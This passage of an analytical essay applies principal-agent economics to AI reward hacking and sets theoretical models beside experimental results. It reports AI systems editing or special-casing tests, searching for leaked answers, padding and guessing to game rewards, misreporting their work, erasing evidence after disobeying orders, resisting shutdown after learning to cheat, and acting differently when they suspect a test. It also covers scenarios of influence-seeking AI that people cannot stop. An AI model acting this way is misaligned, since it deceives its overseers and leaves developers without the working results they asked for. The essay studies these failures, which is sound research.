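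### When a score leaves something out

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) asked when an incomplete score does harm. In their model, the world has several attributes, and the principal always prefers more of each. Resources are limited, so beyond some point more of one attribute means less of another. The designer gives the system a score that depends on only some of the attributes, and the system changes the world until that score is as high as possible.

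Their example is a service that recommends content. The designer cares about ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and the value is the sum of the four. Users have limited attention, so the squares of the four numbers can add up to at most 100. The score counts only ad revenue and engagement quality, which are easier to measure. Suppose that the service starts with high diversity and well-being and that no attribute can fall below zero.

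| Stage | Ad revenue | Engagement quality | Diversity | Well-being | Score | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Best point | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Later | 7 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| Highest score | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The score rises throughout, while the value rises at first and then falls below where it started. The last step is especially bad because it adds only 0.1 to the score and lowers the value by 1.9.

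Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell first prove that if the system settles in a final state, every attribute missing from the score will be at its minimum. If one of them were higher, the system could lower it, use the freed resources to raise an attribute that the score includes, and get a higher score.

That result alone doesn't show that the final state is bad, since the minimum might be tolerable. Their second theorem gives conditions under which the value ends up below any level one cares to name. The proof goes roughly as follows:

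1. Pick a level of value, u, however low, and consider all the possible states worth at least u.
2. One of these states has the highest score. Call it s.
3. Starting from s, lower an attribute that the score leaves out and use the freed resources to raise one that it includes. The result is a possible state with a higher score than s.
4. No state worth at least u scores higher than s, so the new state must be worth less than u.
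5. A system that keeps raising its score will eventually pass the score of s, and from then on the value is below u.

Step 2 requires compactness, which here means, loosely, that pushing the world too far in any direction leads to something impossible or undesirable. Diminishing returns usually have this effect, because each extra unit of ad revenue is worth less than the one before, while each further loss of well-being does more harm. If the attributes always traded one for one at constant value, the system could move resources around forever without doing harm. Step 3 needs at least one missing attribute that can fall far enough. In the table, the loss stops at 14.1 because nothing can go below zero.

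The theorem also assumes that nobody changes the score. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that the designer can gain if the system leaves the attributes missing from the score exactly as it found them, or if the designer keeps updating the score to cover whatever matters most at the time. Updating is safe only if the system doesn't waste resources and changes the world slowly enough for people to react.

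Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) make a similar argument about capability in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, which studies fixed objectives that judge a system only by outcomes. They assume that a very capable system with an unrelated goal would do far more harm than a system acting at random. For example, an untrained humanoid robot falls over and lies there, while a superintelligent one with an arbitrary goal might rearrange the world to suit that goal. Under their conditions, making a capable system safe would take an impractical amount of information about what people want. They also prove that limiting the system's capabilities by the right amount avoids catastrophe and produces something valuable, much as the recommender did well until it passed its best point.

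### Predicting what the system will neglect

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply the multitask model to AI in more detail. They start from five axioms:

1. The quality of the work has N features, and N is at least two.
2. The evaluation covers only K of them, and K is less than N.
3. The system's effort responds to the evaluation.
4. The system has a limited budget of effort, such as computing time.
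5. When the system can combine several tools, many pairs of tools add a new feature of quality, such as whether the output of one is a suitable input for the other.

Each feature improves with effort, with diminishing returns, and feature i is worth wᵢ to the principal. The evaluation gives it a weight of rᵢ. The system then behaves as if its own weights were

- λrᵢ + (1 − λ)wᵢ for a feature that the evaluation covers
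- (1 − λ)wᵢ for a feature that it doesn't cover

where λ, between 0 and 1, is how far the evaluation drives the system's behaviour. The rest comes from what the system has absorbed of the principal's aims. Wang and Huang call these the effective weights. They don't claim that the system consciously maximises anything, only that it behaves as if it did.

Suppose a coding assistant has 21 units of effort to divide between passing tests, writing readable code and keeping the program secure. The quality of each feature is the square root of the effort spent on it, and the developer values all three equally. The evaluator overrates tests and can't detect security flaws, and λ is ½.

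| | Tests | Readability | Security |
|---|---|---|---|
| True weight | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Evaluator's weight | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Effective weight | 2 | 1 | ½ |
| Best use of effort | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Actual use of effort | 16 | 4 | 1 |

The evaluator's score is 14 and the value is 7. If the assistant divided its effort in the best way, the score would be 10.6 and the value 7.9. Security suffers most, and the assistant works on it only because it has absorbed some concern for security.

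Wang and Huang's first proposition generalizes this result. If the evaluation leaves some features out, the system puts too little effort into them, and the principal gets less value than the same effort could have produced. The ratio of effective weight to true weight is 1 − λ for every feature the evaluation misses and higher for every feature it covers. Because total effort is fixed, the system shifts effort away from the missed features.

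They call this ratio the distortion index. In the example it is 2 for tests, 1 for readability and ½ for security. Developers can often calculate the evaluator's weights from the reward model before they release a system, whereas an employer can rarely work out exactly how each part of a job affects a bonus. But to calculate the index, developers also need to know what each feature is really worth, and they will miss any feature that nobody has thought of.

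The dividing line between too much effort and too little is an index of about 1.32 here, not 1 as Wang and Huang claim. It equals the benefit of one more unit of effort under the effective weights divided by the same benefit under the true weights. Readability has an index of exactly 1, yet its effort falls from 7 to 4 because the assistant shifts effort from everything else to the overrated tests. Wang and Huang's claim that a feature with a higher index gets more effort holds only if the features have the same true weight. If security were worth five times as much as tests, the assistant would spend more effort on security than on tests, even though security would still have the lowest index.

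### Does a single score always leave something out?

Wang and Huang argue that the second axiom still holds when a developer uses one overall score that takes everything into account, because a single number gives the system only one dimension of feedback and so controls one direction, leaving all the others uncontrolled.

This doesn't follow. Suppose the evaluator in the example could see all three features and added them up. It would still produce a single number, but the effective weights would all be 1, matching the true weights. The assistant would then spend 7 units on each feature, and there would be no distortion. The principal's own value is also a single number. Wang and Huang have confused how many numbers an evaluator produces with how many features affect those numbers. Their proof requires features that have no effect on the score.

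A single score can also distort effort even when the evaluator overlooks nothing. If the evaluator gave security a weight of 1 but still gave tests a weight of 3, the value would be about 7.5, which is better than 7 but below the best possible.

So the proposition holds for evaluators that miss something. Most probably do, but this has to be checked for each one. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, give the example of a flawed evaluator that awards the same score to a valid mathematical proof and a fabricated argument. An evaluator that checks proofs in a formal language wouldn't have that flaw.

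### More tools, more to check

Wang and Huang also argue that the problem gets worse as AI systems gain tools such as web browsers, code editors and email. With T tools, they assume that the number of features is at least

T + αT(T − 1)/2

where α is the share of pairs that interact in a way that matters. The second term grows with the square of T. Unless the developer's spending on evaluation grows as fast, the share of features it covers must fall towards zero.

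They prove this much. They also say that the severity of reward hacking then increases "without bound", but their first proposition shows only that there is some loss, and in their model the loss can shrink again. The table below assumes that every pair of tools interacts and that the developer can check two features per tool. As in the coding example, the features are equally valuable, λ is ½, and the evaluator gives the features it checks a weight of 3.

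| Tools | Features | Features checked | Coverage | Value as a share of the best possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15 | 10 | 67% | 90% |
| 10 | 55 | 20 | 36% | 82% |
| 20 | 210 | 40 | 19% | 80% |
| 50 | 1,275 | 100 | 8% | 84% |
| 200 | 20,100 | 400 | 2% | 93% |

When the evaluator checks almost nothing, little effort is drawn away from unchecked work, and the system mostly follows the aims it has absorbed. This is reassuring only if those aims are good. If the system cared only about the score, the value with 50 tools would be 28% of the best possible, and it would keep falling as tools were added. The effect of adding tools therefore depends heavily on what the system does when nobody is scoring it. Wang and Huang sensibly suggest testing this by giving the same model more and more tools and measuring the quality of work that the evaluation doesn't cover.

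Wang and Huang also offer two conjectures, which they separate from their proofs. The analysis so far assumes that the system doesn't try to change how it is evaluated. A more capable system might spend some of its effort on making its work harder to evaluate, as the Colombian officers did when they obstructed the courts. Wang and Huang conjecture that this becomes worthwhile for the system above some threshold of capability, and that beyond it a more capable system could leave the principal worse off. They argue that ordinary effort brings diminishing returns while the benefit of weakening the evaluation grows. They haven't shown that this holds in general, and the argument depends partly on the assumption that evaluation gets less reliable as systems become more capable.

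### Where an AI system differs from an employee

The contractor could take another job, so the city has to offer enough to attract him and compensate him for strain and risk. A developer can train an AI system without its agreement, so the fixed part of the pay, which in the economic models determines how the two sides share the gains, has no obvious equivalent.

An AI system also has no particular reason to dislike risk. Without risk aversion, the best piece rate in the one-task formula is 1, however noisy the measure. This removes one of the main reasons for weak incentives, although noise can still harm training by rewarding lucky results. Baker's analysis of distortion carries over better than the one-task model because distortion doesn't depend on anyone's attitude to risk.

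The size of the reward also matters less for an AI system than for a contractor. If the city halves its piece rate, the contractor does less work because the work is tiring, but if a developer halves every score, the same behaviour still scores highest. Scaling down every score therefore doesn't help unless the score has to compete with something else. Training on human feedback commonly includes a penalty for moving too far from the original model, as Wang and colleagues describe, and this has roughly the same effect as the contractor's tiredness. The relative weights of different features matter in either case, so the advice about the self-driving car still applies.

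Selling the business to the agent is another remedy that is hard to transfer to AI systems. A franchisee looks after the restaurant because he already cares about its profits. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield note that "selling" Facebook to its news feed algorithm would mean giving the algorithm all the values that Facebook's users and advertisers care about, which is the problem the developer started with.

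The most fundamental difference is probably that training changes the system rather than paying it. A contractor reads the contract, wants the money and works out how to get it. Training makes whatever led to a high score more likely next time, and the system may never know that a score exists. *Reward is not the optimization target* (Turner, 2022) defines a "reward optimizer" as an agent that reliably prefers getting the reward without doing the task to doing the task without the reward. An agent trained to eat pizza would be one if it chose the reward over the pizza. Turner argues that we shouldn't expect training to produce such agents, and later specified that the claim is about a family of methods called policy gradients.

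On this view, training is more like the change in who worked at Safelite than like paying its installers by the windshield. A company that keeps its highest scorers ends up with people who score well, whatever their reasons.

Others think reward-seeking is quite likely. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* calls it a natural hypothesis because it is a simple goal that leads to high scores without unnecessary reasoning. In *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, Mallen and Shlegeris (2025) list several rival views. A system might pursue reward for its own sake, follow a collection of habits built up in training, or have some almost arbitrary long-term goal. All of these could produce high scores in training, so a developer can't tell from the scores alone which is correct.

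What an AI system wants may not matter much to its behaviour during training, but it matters more afterwards. If neglecting security raises the score, training will favour neglect whatever the system wants. A contractor who fills holes badly for the money has no reason to keep doing so once the city pays a fixed wage. But a system that learned careless habits may keep them when nobody is scoring it, and a system with some other goal may behave in ways that its training scores did not reveal.

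Economists generally assume that the principal knows everything the agent could do but can't see which action it chose. An AI developer, by contrast, can often record each step a system takes and inspect the reward function that scored it, yet still fail to foresee the strategy that earns the highest score.

### The dispute over AI risk

This last difference is central to a dispute about whether agency theory gives any reason to fear advanced AI. The dispute began with *What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019), which describes two ways AI could go badly without a sudden takeover by one malicious system. In the first, machine learning makes society much better at pursuing goals that are easy to measure. Police forces reduce reported crime rather than actual crime, and companies raise profits by manipulating customers. People notice and improve the measures for a while, but eventually the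 systems become too complex for them to correct. In the second, training happens to produce systems that seek influence. These systems behave well while that is useful to them and stop when they no longer need to.

The economist Robin Hanson objected that this conflicts with what economists know about agents. The principal-agent literature measures part of the cost of delegation as agency rents, which are what agents earn beyond the minimum needed to get them to do the job. Rents depend on factors like hidden information, noisy results and a lack of competing agents. But Hanson (2019), in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, writes that "this literature has not found that smarter agents are more problematic". Its models usually assume perfectly rational agents, and the losses are still modest. Hanson gives the example of a rich twelve-year-old who needs someone to manage the family's wealth,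 and argues it is far from obvious that the child would do worse with cleverer managers. He thinks anyone who claims that AI is different should have to show why.

The child ruler was a poor choice of example, because some child rulers were deposed by the people who governed for them. Armstrong (2019), in *And the AI would have got away with it too, if*, cites Edward V of England, whose protector deposed and probably killed him, and a ten-year-old king of Ayutthaya, whose chief administrator deposed him after 36 days. Armstrong argues that economists find modest losses because they study places where courts and rivals punish betrayal. A commenter fairly objected that a list of deposed children proves little unless advisers deposed child rulers more often than they deposed adult ones.

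Carlier and Davidson (2020), in *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?*, asked Christiano whether his scenario required enormous rents. He said it didn't, and that AI systems could earn ordinary rents while people still got richer, just as Americans can gain from a richer China. He worried that AI systems would collectively gain influence over the future and might later come into conflict with people. Carlier and Davidson conclude that agency theory can help estimate how much AI systems might earn, but not what they would do with their earnings.

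They also considered the older scenario in which a single system suddenly becomes far more capable than people and pursues its goal in a way its designers never imagined. Standard models can't represent this, because their principal knows all the agent's possible actions. The economist Daniel Garrett told them that a model in which the principal doesn't know them all would be easy to write. If a principal rewards lower carbon emissions and doesn't know that one way to lower them is a chemical reaction that would indirectly kill everyone, "she could end up providing incentives to kill everyone". Economists may have ignored such models because the conclusion follows so directly from the assumption.

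Carlier and Davidson also searched for models in which the principal is less rational than the agent, and found only two. The lack of work on smarter agents is therefore weak evidence that such agents are safe. Hanson replied that real principals are often unaware of what their agents can do, and that economists would have had good reason to model this if it caused many of the failures they try to explain. Ben Garfinkel separately questioned Christiano's first scenario, on the grounds that people seem to have pursued more and more measures, with increasing effort, since the industrial revolution, and life has generally improved.

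An agent's cleverness can hurt the principal when the measure is bad enough, though Hanson is right that nobody has shown that smarter agents are worse in general. The contractor who knew which streets had shallow holes was worth less than a tenth as much to the city as one who didn't know, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe a system that does more harm the further it optimises. In both cases, the same ability would help if the measure were right.

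In the standard models, the principal's losses stay small partly because a principal who understands the situation can always refuse to hire anyone. Carlier and Davidson similarly argue that people would soon stop using AI systems if they couldn't enforce the terms. Commenters replied that people might not notice in time, or might accept small losses for large benefits. In a 2021 interview on AXRP, an AI safety podcast, Christiano doubted that people could stop at all once they had delegated most of their work to something like 100 billion AI workers. He argued that by then people would have no alternative, and the workers could prevent them from going back.

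## Experiments on AI systems rewarded by score

A developer can test the same contract thousands of times on copies of one AI agent, record every step, and judge the work by a standard the agent never saw. A city could not do this with its human contractors. Researchers have therefore measured gaming by AI systems, which they call reward hacking, more closely than anyone has measured it in people.

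The early examples were accidents. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) describe in *ImpossibleBench* a 1998 case in which an evolutionary algorithm, a program that improves designs by trial and selection, had to land aircraft in a simulator. It earned a perfect score by applying a force so large that the simulator's arithmetic overflowed and recorded it as zero.

In 2016 OpenAI trained an agent to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. The aim is to finish the race quickly, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the course, and OpenAI rewarded the agent for scoring points. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and hit three targets each time they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, rammed other boats and never finished the race, yet its average score was about 20% higher than that of human players.

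### How true quality rises and then falls

People are too slow and expensive to score millions of answers, so developers often train a reward model to predict which ones people would prefer. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured what happens as a language model gets better and better at pleasing a reward model. Asking people at every stage would have cost too much, so they used an artificial judge:

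1. A large reward model played the part of the human judge. Its score counted as true quality.
2. The researchers trained smaller reward models, the proxies, to predict the large model's choices.
3. They pushed a language model towards answers that a proxy scored highly. One method was reinforcement learning. The other was "best of n", in which the language model writes n answers and the proxy picks one.
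4. Along the way, they also scored the answers with the large model.

The proxy's score kept rising, while the true score rose, peaked and then fell. For best of n, the gain in true quality followed

d(a − bd)

and for reinforcement learning it followed d(a − b ln d). Here d is the distance between the language model's new answers and its original ones (strictly, the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ). The constants a and b depend on the proxy. A larger a means that following the proxy helps more at first, and a larger b means that the benefit runs out sooner. The distance grows slowly, from about 1.2 for the best of 10 answers to about 2.4 for the best of 1,000.

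Raising the piece rate in the pothole example produces the same curve as best of n. When the contractor's tasks compete, the city's gain over a fixed wage is α(4 − 8α/9), where α is the piece rate. In both formulas, the gain returns to zero at twice the value where it peaks.

The contractor's repairs and the language model's answers get worse for different reasons. The contractor's repairs get worse because working faster leaves him less effort for care. The model's answers get worse because the proxy overrates some bad answers, and a harder search for high scores finds more of them. In Manheim and Garrabrant's terms, the model's decline is regressional and extremal Goodhart. The city also has to raise the piece rate to move along its curve, whereas a developer only has to continue training.

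The peak was higher with larger proxies and with proxies trained on more data. Larger language models gained less from optimisation but overoptimised by about the same amount. This gives some support to Hanson's doubt that smarter agents are more of a problem, although the study compared only a few sizes and used another model in place of a human.

### Longer answers

Reward models have biases that a language model can exploit, and the best known is a bias toward longer answers. Prasann Singhal and co-authors (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, studied three sets of preference data and found that much of the rise in reward during training came from longer answers. When they rewarded only length, they reproduced most of the improvement from ordinary training.

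This padding isn't all waste, since a fuller answer is sometimes more useful. The measured improvement is also hard to interpret, because another AI system judged it and may also have favored longer answers.

Length is one of several features that reward models tend to score highly. *HARVE* (2026) introduced a test with 1,203 pairs of answers, each with one good answer and one that games the reward model. Some of the gaming answers cite fake authorities, some agree too readily with the user, some answer a slightly different question, and some hide factual errors behind polished writing. Wang and colleagues suggest that these features do well because they are easier to produce than better reasoning.

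### Paying for brevity as well

If a reward model favours long answers, an obvious remedy is to add a reward for short ones. In *Multi-Reward Hacking*, Li, Woo and colleagues (2026) tested the effects of combining rewards in this way. They trained language models on mathematics problems, with one reward for a correct answer and another for an answer under 200 tokens. A developer might sensibly want either quality, and some answers could earn both rewards.

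The table gives results for Qwen3-4B, a small model. A problem counts as solved if at least one of four attempts is right.

| What earned a reward | Problems solved | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (the model before this training) | 7.6% | 497 |
| Correctness | 63.4% | 310 |
| Correctness and brevity, equally | 22.0% | 9 |
| Correctness, with extra for brevity only if correct | 58.1% | 175 |

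With equal rewards, the model stopped working through problems and guessed. In one example, a smaller model had to find the remainder when 46 to the power of 925 is divided by 21. After training on correctness alone, it worked through the problem in 205 tokens and correctly answered 4. After training on both rewards, it used eight tokens and gave the wrong answer, 1.

Li and colleagues explain this with a model in which the system chooses between two strategies. Suppose there are 100 questions, with one point for each correct answer and one for each short answer. Guessing always gives a short answer and is right 10 times, for 110 points. Proper work is right 91 times and short 10 times, for 101 points. The gap per question is

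(1 − η)(1 − ρ)

where η is the chance that an answer satisfies both rewards at once, here 0.1, and ρ is the chance that an honest attempt succeeds in the remaining cases, here 0.9. The gap is positive whenever both are below 1. Li and colleagues prove that a common training method, averaged over its random variation, then ends up guessing every time, even if the system starts out strongly inclined to do the work. If correctness matters nine times as much to the developer as brevity, guessing is worth 19 out of 100 and proper work 83.

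On hard questions, a small reward for brevity affects training as strongly as a large one, because this training method compares several answers to the same question and rescales their scores before learning from them. If none of eight answers is correct and four are short, the short ones get +1 and the long ones −1, whether brevity was worth half a point or a hundredth. Lowering the reward therefore doesn't weaken the incentive on these questions, though paying a contractor less for brevity would.

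The experiments' results mostly agree. In a harsher version, models earned the second reward for any negative answer, although only about 5% of the correct answers were negative. When correctness carried 90% of the weight, Qwen3-4B still solved 61.6% of problems, but the smaller Qwen3-1.7B almost always gave negative answers and solved 4%. Lowering the weight on the second reward only delayed the smaller model's collapse.

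Li and colleagues also tried rewarding only answers that were both correct and short. This resembles the contract that MacDonald and Marx recommend for people, but it led to the same nine-token guesses, likely because long correct answers now earned no reward and guesses were occasionally right. The same kind of failure occurred in programming, where rewarding speed led models to write fast programs that did the wrong thing.

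These second rewards were artificial, and a developer who saw nine-token answers to mathematics problems would soon stop the training. A subtler loss of quality would be harder to spot. The experiment also shows that measuring everything the principal wants isn't enough if one part of the reward is much easier to earn than the rest. Campbell's employment office had the same problem when it counted placements.

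### Programs that have to pass tests

Models can cheat on software tests too, even though these look like a better measure than a reward model's score because a program either passes or fails. In June 2025, METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, reported that recent leading models were reward hacking. As Zhong and colleagues describe it, models such as OpenAI's o3 cheated in increasingly sophisticated ways on research tasks, and in one case interfered with the clock that the scoring program relied on.

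Cheating is often hard to tell from an unusual solution. Zhong and colleagues avoided this problem by altering the tests in existing programming tasks to contradict the written instructions, which made honest success impossible. For example, the instructions might describe a function that recognises prime numbers, while a test passes only if the function classifies 7 as not prime. A program that follows the instructions must fail, so every pass is a violation. The models could see and edit the tests, but were told not to change them.

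| Tasks | Change to the tests | GPT-5's cheating rate |
|---|---|---|
| 103 short programming problems | One expected result is wrong | 2.9% |
| 349 bugs in real software projects | One expected result is wrong | 76% |
| The same 349 bugs | Two tests contradict each other | 54% |

o3 cheated 49% of the time on the contradictory tests for real software, and Claude Opus 4.1 cheated 50% of the time. The Claude models mostly edited the tests. OpenAI's models used a wider range of methods, including writing programs that recognised a particular test and returned the result needed to pass it.

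Cheating depended heavily on the wording of the instructions. On the short problems with contradictory tests, GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time under a loose prompt and 1% under a strict one, which told it to stop and explain if it found a faulty test. The loosest prompt asked for a program that followed the specification and also passed all the tests. A model couldn't do both, so "cheating" is a slightly unfair word for those cases. The 54% and 76% in the table come from strict instructions, so that objection doesn't apply to them.

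Letting the models flag a task for human attention and stop also reduced cheating in some of them. On the contradictory tests for real software, GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, but Claude Opus 4.1 improved much less.

### Looking for the answer

Other tasks can be done honestly but are hard. In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) gave nine models 20 difficult tasks from large open-source projects, such as the Linux operating system, and ran each task three times per model. Developers had already fixed these problems in later versions of the software. Gui removed those versions and cut off internet access, so the models could not find the existing fixes instead of working out their own.

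Nearly every model looked for the existing fix anyway. They usually tried the task honestly first. When they got stuck, some searched the project's history for later changes, then the hidden storage underneath it, and finally the rest of the computer. One model wrote in its reasoning that the task looked like a benchmark and that the fix might still be in the files. The models differed a great deal. MiniMax M3.1 Flash searched for the fix in nine of the last ten tasks, while Kimi K2.7 Code did nothing suspicious in those ten except for one search that Gui considers ordinary engineering. The same is true of Claude Opus 4.8 across all 20 tasks.

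Gui thinks the models learned this habit in training environments that leaked their answers. This is plausible because such leaks are common, but the study didn't test it. The study also counts attempts rather than successes, and some of those attempts would be good practice elsewhere. A programmer who finds an existing fix for a bug should normally use it. Whether searching for a fix is gaming depends on whether the principal wants a working program or evidence that the agent can write one.

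Gui found more attempts to cheat on harder tasks, but Zhong and colleagues found more cheating on impossible versions of easier ones. These results are compatible because difficulty has different effects in the two experiments. Honest work takes more effort on Gui's harder tasks, so a shortcut becomes more attractive. In *ImpossibleBench*, honest work is never rewarded, and a complicated task mainly makes cheating harder, because the model still has to understand the software to cheat.

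The difficulty of cheating also matters in a simpler setting. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) had five models play the word game Wordle on a computer that also held a file with the solution. The researchers made the file harder to get at over six levels, from in plain sight to encrypted and buried among many folders. The average cheating rate fell with each increase in difficulty. Two of the models cheated every time when the file was in plain sight and never at the other five levels.

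### Whether gaming spreads to other misconduct

Researchers have taught AI systems to game one kind of score and then examined how they behave in other situations. The experiments test whether an agent that learns to cheat on one measure, like a contractor who bills for imaginary potholes, also becomes dishonest in other ways.

*School of Reward Hacks* (2025), by Mia Taylor and co-authors, is a set of small tasks that each state an obviously flawed method for grading the answer. One example, cited by Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, is a thank-you note that scores points for phrases like "grateful". Each task comes with a sample answer that games the grade and one that doesn't. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (2026) gives these answers to an AI judge as a guide. Taylor and co-authors trained models on the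 gaming answers. The models then gamed other tasks, and GPT-4.1 also showed unrelated misconduct, such as resisting shutdown. However, these models had copied gaming from examples rather than discovering it while pursuing a reward.

Anthropic used a setup closer to ordinary training in a November 2025 study, *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL*. Models that learned to cheat in its coding environments also became more likely to deceive people and sabotage work. An independent group then repeated the experiment in a simpler, publicly available environment. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) reports that models that learned to cheat there also became more misaligned on other tests, while training in environments without a way to cheat reduced misalignment. This suggests that the cheating caused the misalignment, rather than reinforcement learning in general.

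In both studies, the damage was also smaller when the instructions during training said that exploiting the score was acceptable. *Shallow Beliefs* tried to get the same result by first training models on documents that presented cheating as acceptable. The models seemed to believe the documents, but the misconduct spread anyway.

Khursheed and colleagues found that cheating spread easily to similar tasks but only slightly to different ones. They trained gpt-oss-20b, a small OpenAI model, in coding environments that rewarded cheating. Its cheating rate on the short problems from *ImpossibleBench* rose from 3% to 38%. The rate rose much less on the writing tasks in *School of Reward Hacks*, where the model already cheated often.

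They also gave some models a set of rules beforehand, including never to game an evaluation, but these models still learned to cheat on coding tasks. In a second experiment, they rewarded harmful answers when the request looked like a mathematics problem. The models with rules eventually gave such answers about as often as the model without them. In 92% of these cases, their reasoning included an argument that the rules didn't apply, for example because a home-made knife was "just a small weapon", compared with 34% for the model without rules. The teaching contractors in Texarkana similarly justified coaching pupils on the test, though they had a better argument.

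Learning to cheat may also make a system more sensitive to whoever gives the score. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) trained copies of a model on documents that made opposite claims about which programming style the grader preferred, then compared the code they wrote. Two models that had previously learned to cheat followed the grader's supposed preference much more than the originals did. These results don't settle Turner's doubts about whether trained systems want reward for its own sake, since a model can cater to a grader out of habit.

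### Whether gaming is becoming rarer

Developers publish some cheating rates in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. The rates in the table come from impossible tasks, like the ones in *ImpossibleBench*, so they are weak evidence of how often a model cheats when it can succeed honestly. The figures for Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview are from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview, as summarised in *Reward Hacking*. The figures for Claude Opus 4.7 are from the technology site allthings.how.

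| Model | Coding | Coding, with a warning not to cheat | Using a computer's screen | The same, with a warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 45% | 37.5% | 24.0% | 31.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 45% | 12.5% | – | – |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 37.5% | 20% | 13.3% | 3.8% |

The newer models are much better at obeying a warning, but without one, cheating rates on the coding tasks have hardly changed. These rates are all multiples of 2.5%, which would fit a test of only 40 attempts. If so, Mythos Preview cheated in three fewer attempts than Opus 4.6, a difference that chance could easily explain. A small test might also explain why Opus 4.6 appears to cheat more on the screen tasks after a warning.

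Other measures have improved more. Digital Applied's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 gave a dishonest summary of its code in 4.6% of cases, compared with 65.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Gui concludes from Opus 4.8's clean record that earlier reports of Claude models searching for leaked answers no longer apply. But a model that stops using one shortcut can still use others, and Opus 4.7 still tried to cheat on nearly half of the impossible tasks when nobody told it not to.

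Some of the remaining behaviour is harder to count. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic lists quietly reinterpreting a problem, making up input data, citing sources the model hadn't consulted, and finding narrow readings of explicit rules. Anthropic found no clear case of deception unrelated to the task. Futurism's *Rogue's Gallery* describes a 2026 METR study in which an OpenAI model ignored an order to use particular software and then added code to erase the evidence. In the same study, an Anthropic model used a loophole after a researcher had told it not to cheat. The METR researchers didn't think this was a reason for alarm yet.

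Measured rates are also becoming harder to interpret because models increasingly recognise tests. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), cheema discusses an audit of Claude Mythos 5.2, one of Anthropic's newest models in November. In 43% of the transcripts, investigators found signs inside the model that it treated the situation as a test and let this affect a substantive choice. The figure for Claude Opus 5 was 32%. cheema complains that Anthropic gives little indication of how this changes the model's behaviour. A low cheating rate may therefore only show that a model rarely cheats when it suspects a test.

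The evidence suggests that gaming by the Claude models has become rarer when the developer explicitly forbids it. There is much less evidence of a decline when the developer doesn't mention it, which is when an incomplete reward causes most of its harm.

### What resembles human gaming and what doesn't

Most of this behaviour fits the mechanisms that raised the counts of rat tails and bank accounts.

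| Mechanism | AI systems | People |
|---|---|---|
| Neglecting what the score misses | The boat agent never finished the race | Factory workers on a bonus made more mistakes |
| Collecting the same item repeatedly | The boat agent hit targets that reappeared | Hanoi's rat hunters let rats go to breed |
| Splitting or padding | Models wrote longer answers, or more phrases like "grateful" | Branches opened several accounts for one customer |
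| Fabrication | Programs recognised a test and produced the result it wanted | Soldiers presented murdered civilians as guerrillas |
| Interfering with the check | Models edited the tests | Bank employees changed customers' phone numbers to avoid surveys |

The effect of wording is one of a few findings with no close parallel in the human cases. A few extra sentences cut GPT-5's cheating rate from 92% to 1% without changing what it stood to gain. A contractor who makes $100 by billing for a pothole that doesn't exist is unlikely to stop because the city adds a polite request to the contract.

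AI systems also keep gaming when they have nothing to gain. Gui's models were not in training, so finding the answer would have earned them nothing. Habits persist in people too, but they play a much smaller part in the human cases than money, promotion or fear of dismissal.

AI systems can also be more uniform than people in how they exploit a reward. By Jacob and Levitt's estimate, most Chicago teachers were honest, but in the experiments with two rewards, some models gave a negative answer almost every time. Training can make a system use one successful trick almost constantly, and every copy of the system then does the same. This makes the trick easier to notice than cheating by a few teachers in a large city.

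Most surprisingly, the models in *Shallow Beliefs* became more misaligned on tests unrelated to the score they had learned to game. Wells Fargo's employees went from selling unnecessary accounts to forging signatures, but both raised the same count. People who cheat at work may also start to misbehave in unrelated ways, but the studies of piece rates and test scores didn't look for this.

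## Ways to reduce the distortion

Most remedies for gaming address only one mechanism. Having an inspector confirm that every hole on the bill existed doesn't stop a contractor from digging holes to repair, and a ban on digging does nothing about hurried repairs. A principal therefore often needs several remedies at once, and all of them cost something.

### Paying less for each item

Cutting the piece rate makes every kind of gaming less profitable, but it does the same to honest work, which is the first to disappear. If the city cuts its rate from $100 to $60, an agent loses $10 on a sound repair but still makes $35 on a bad one and $60 on an invented one.

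The city therefore has to cover the cost of honest work another way. It could pay the crew a weekly wage, supply the asphalt and add a bonus of $10 for each hole filled. The crew would then earn $10 instead of $100 for claiming to have filled a hole that doesn't exist. Removing the bonus leaves a fixed wage, which suits the home builder, who stops being careful as soon as working faster earns any extra money.

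Replacing pay per unit with a fixed wage reduces effort. Safelite got about 20% more windshields from the same installers by paying for each one, and would probably have lost much of that gain by going back to hourly wages. A fixed wage may not even remove the incentive to inflate the count, because people also want promotion and fear dismissal. Amazon didn't pay its engineers by the token, but some of them still inflated their token totals.

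### Giving the tasks to different people

In Holmström and Milgrom's model, an employer can also prevent neglect by grouping tasks by how easy they are to measure. One worker does the measurable tasks for a strong incentive, and another does the rest for a fixed wage. A city could pay drivers by the load to haul asphalt and pay the crew that lays it a weekly wage. Because the drivers do no repairs, paying them by the load can't lead them to neglect that work.

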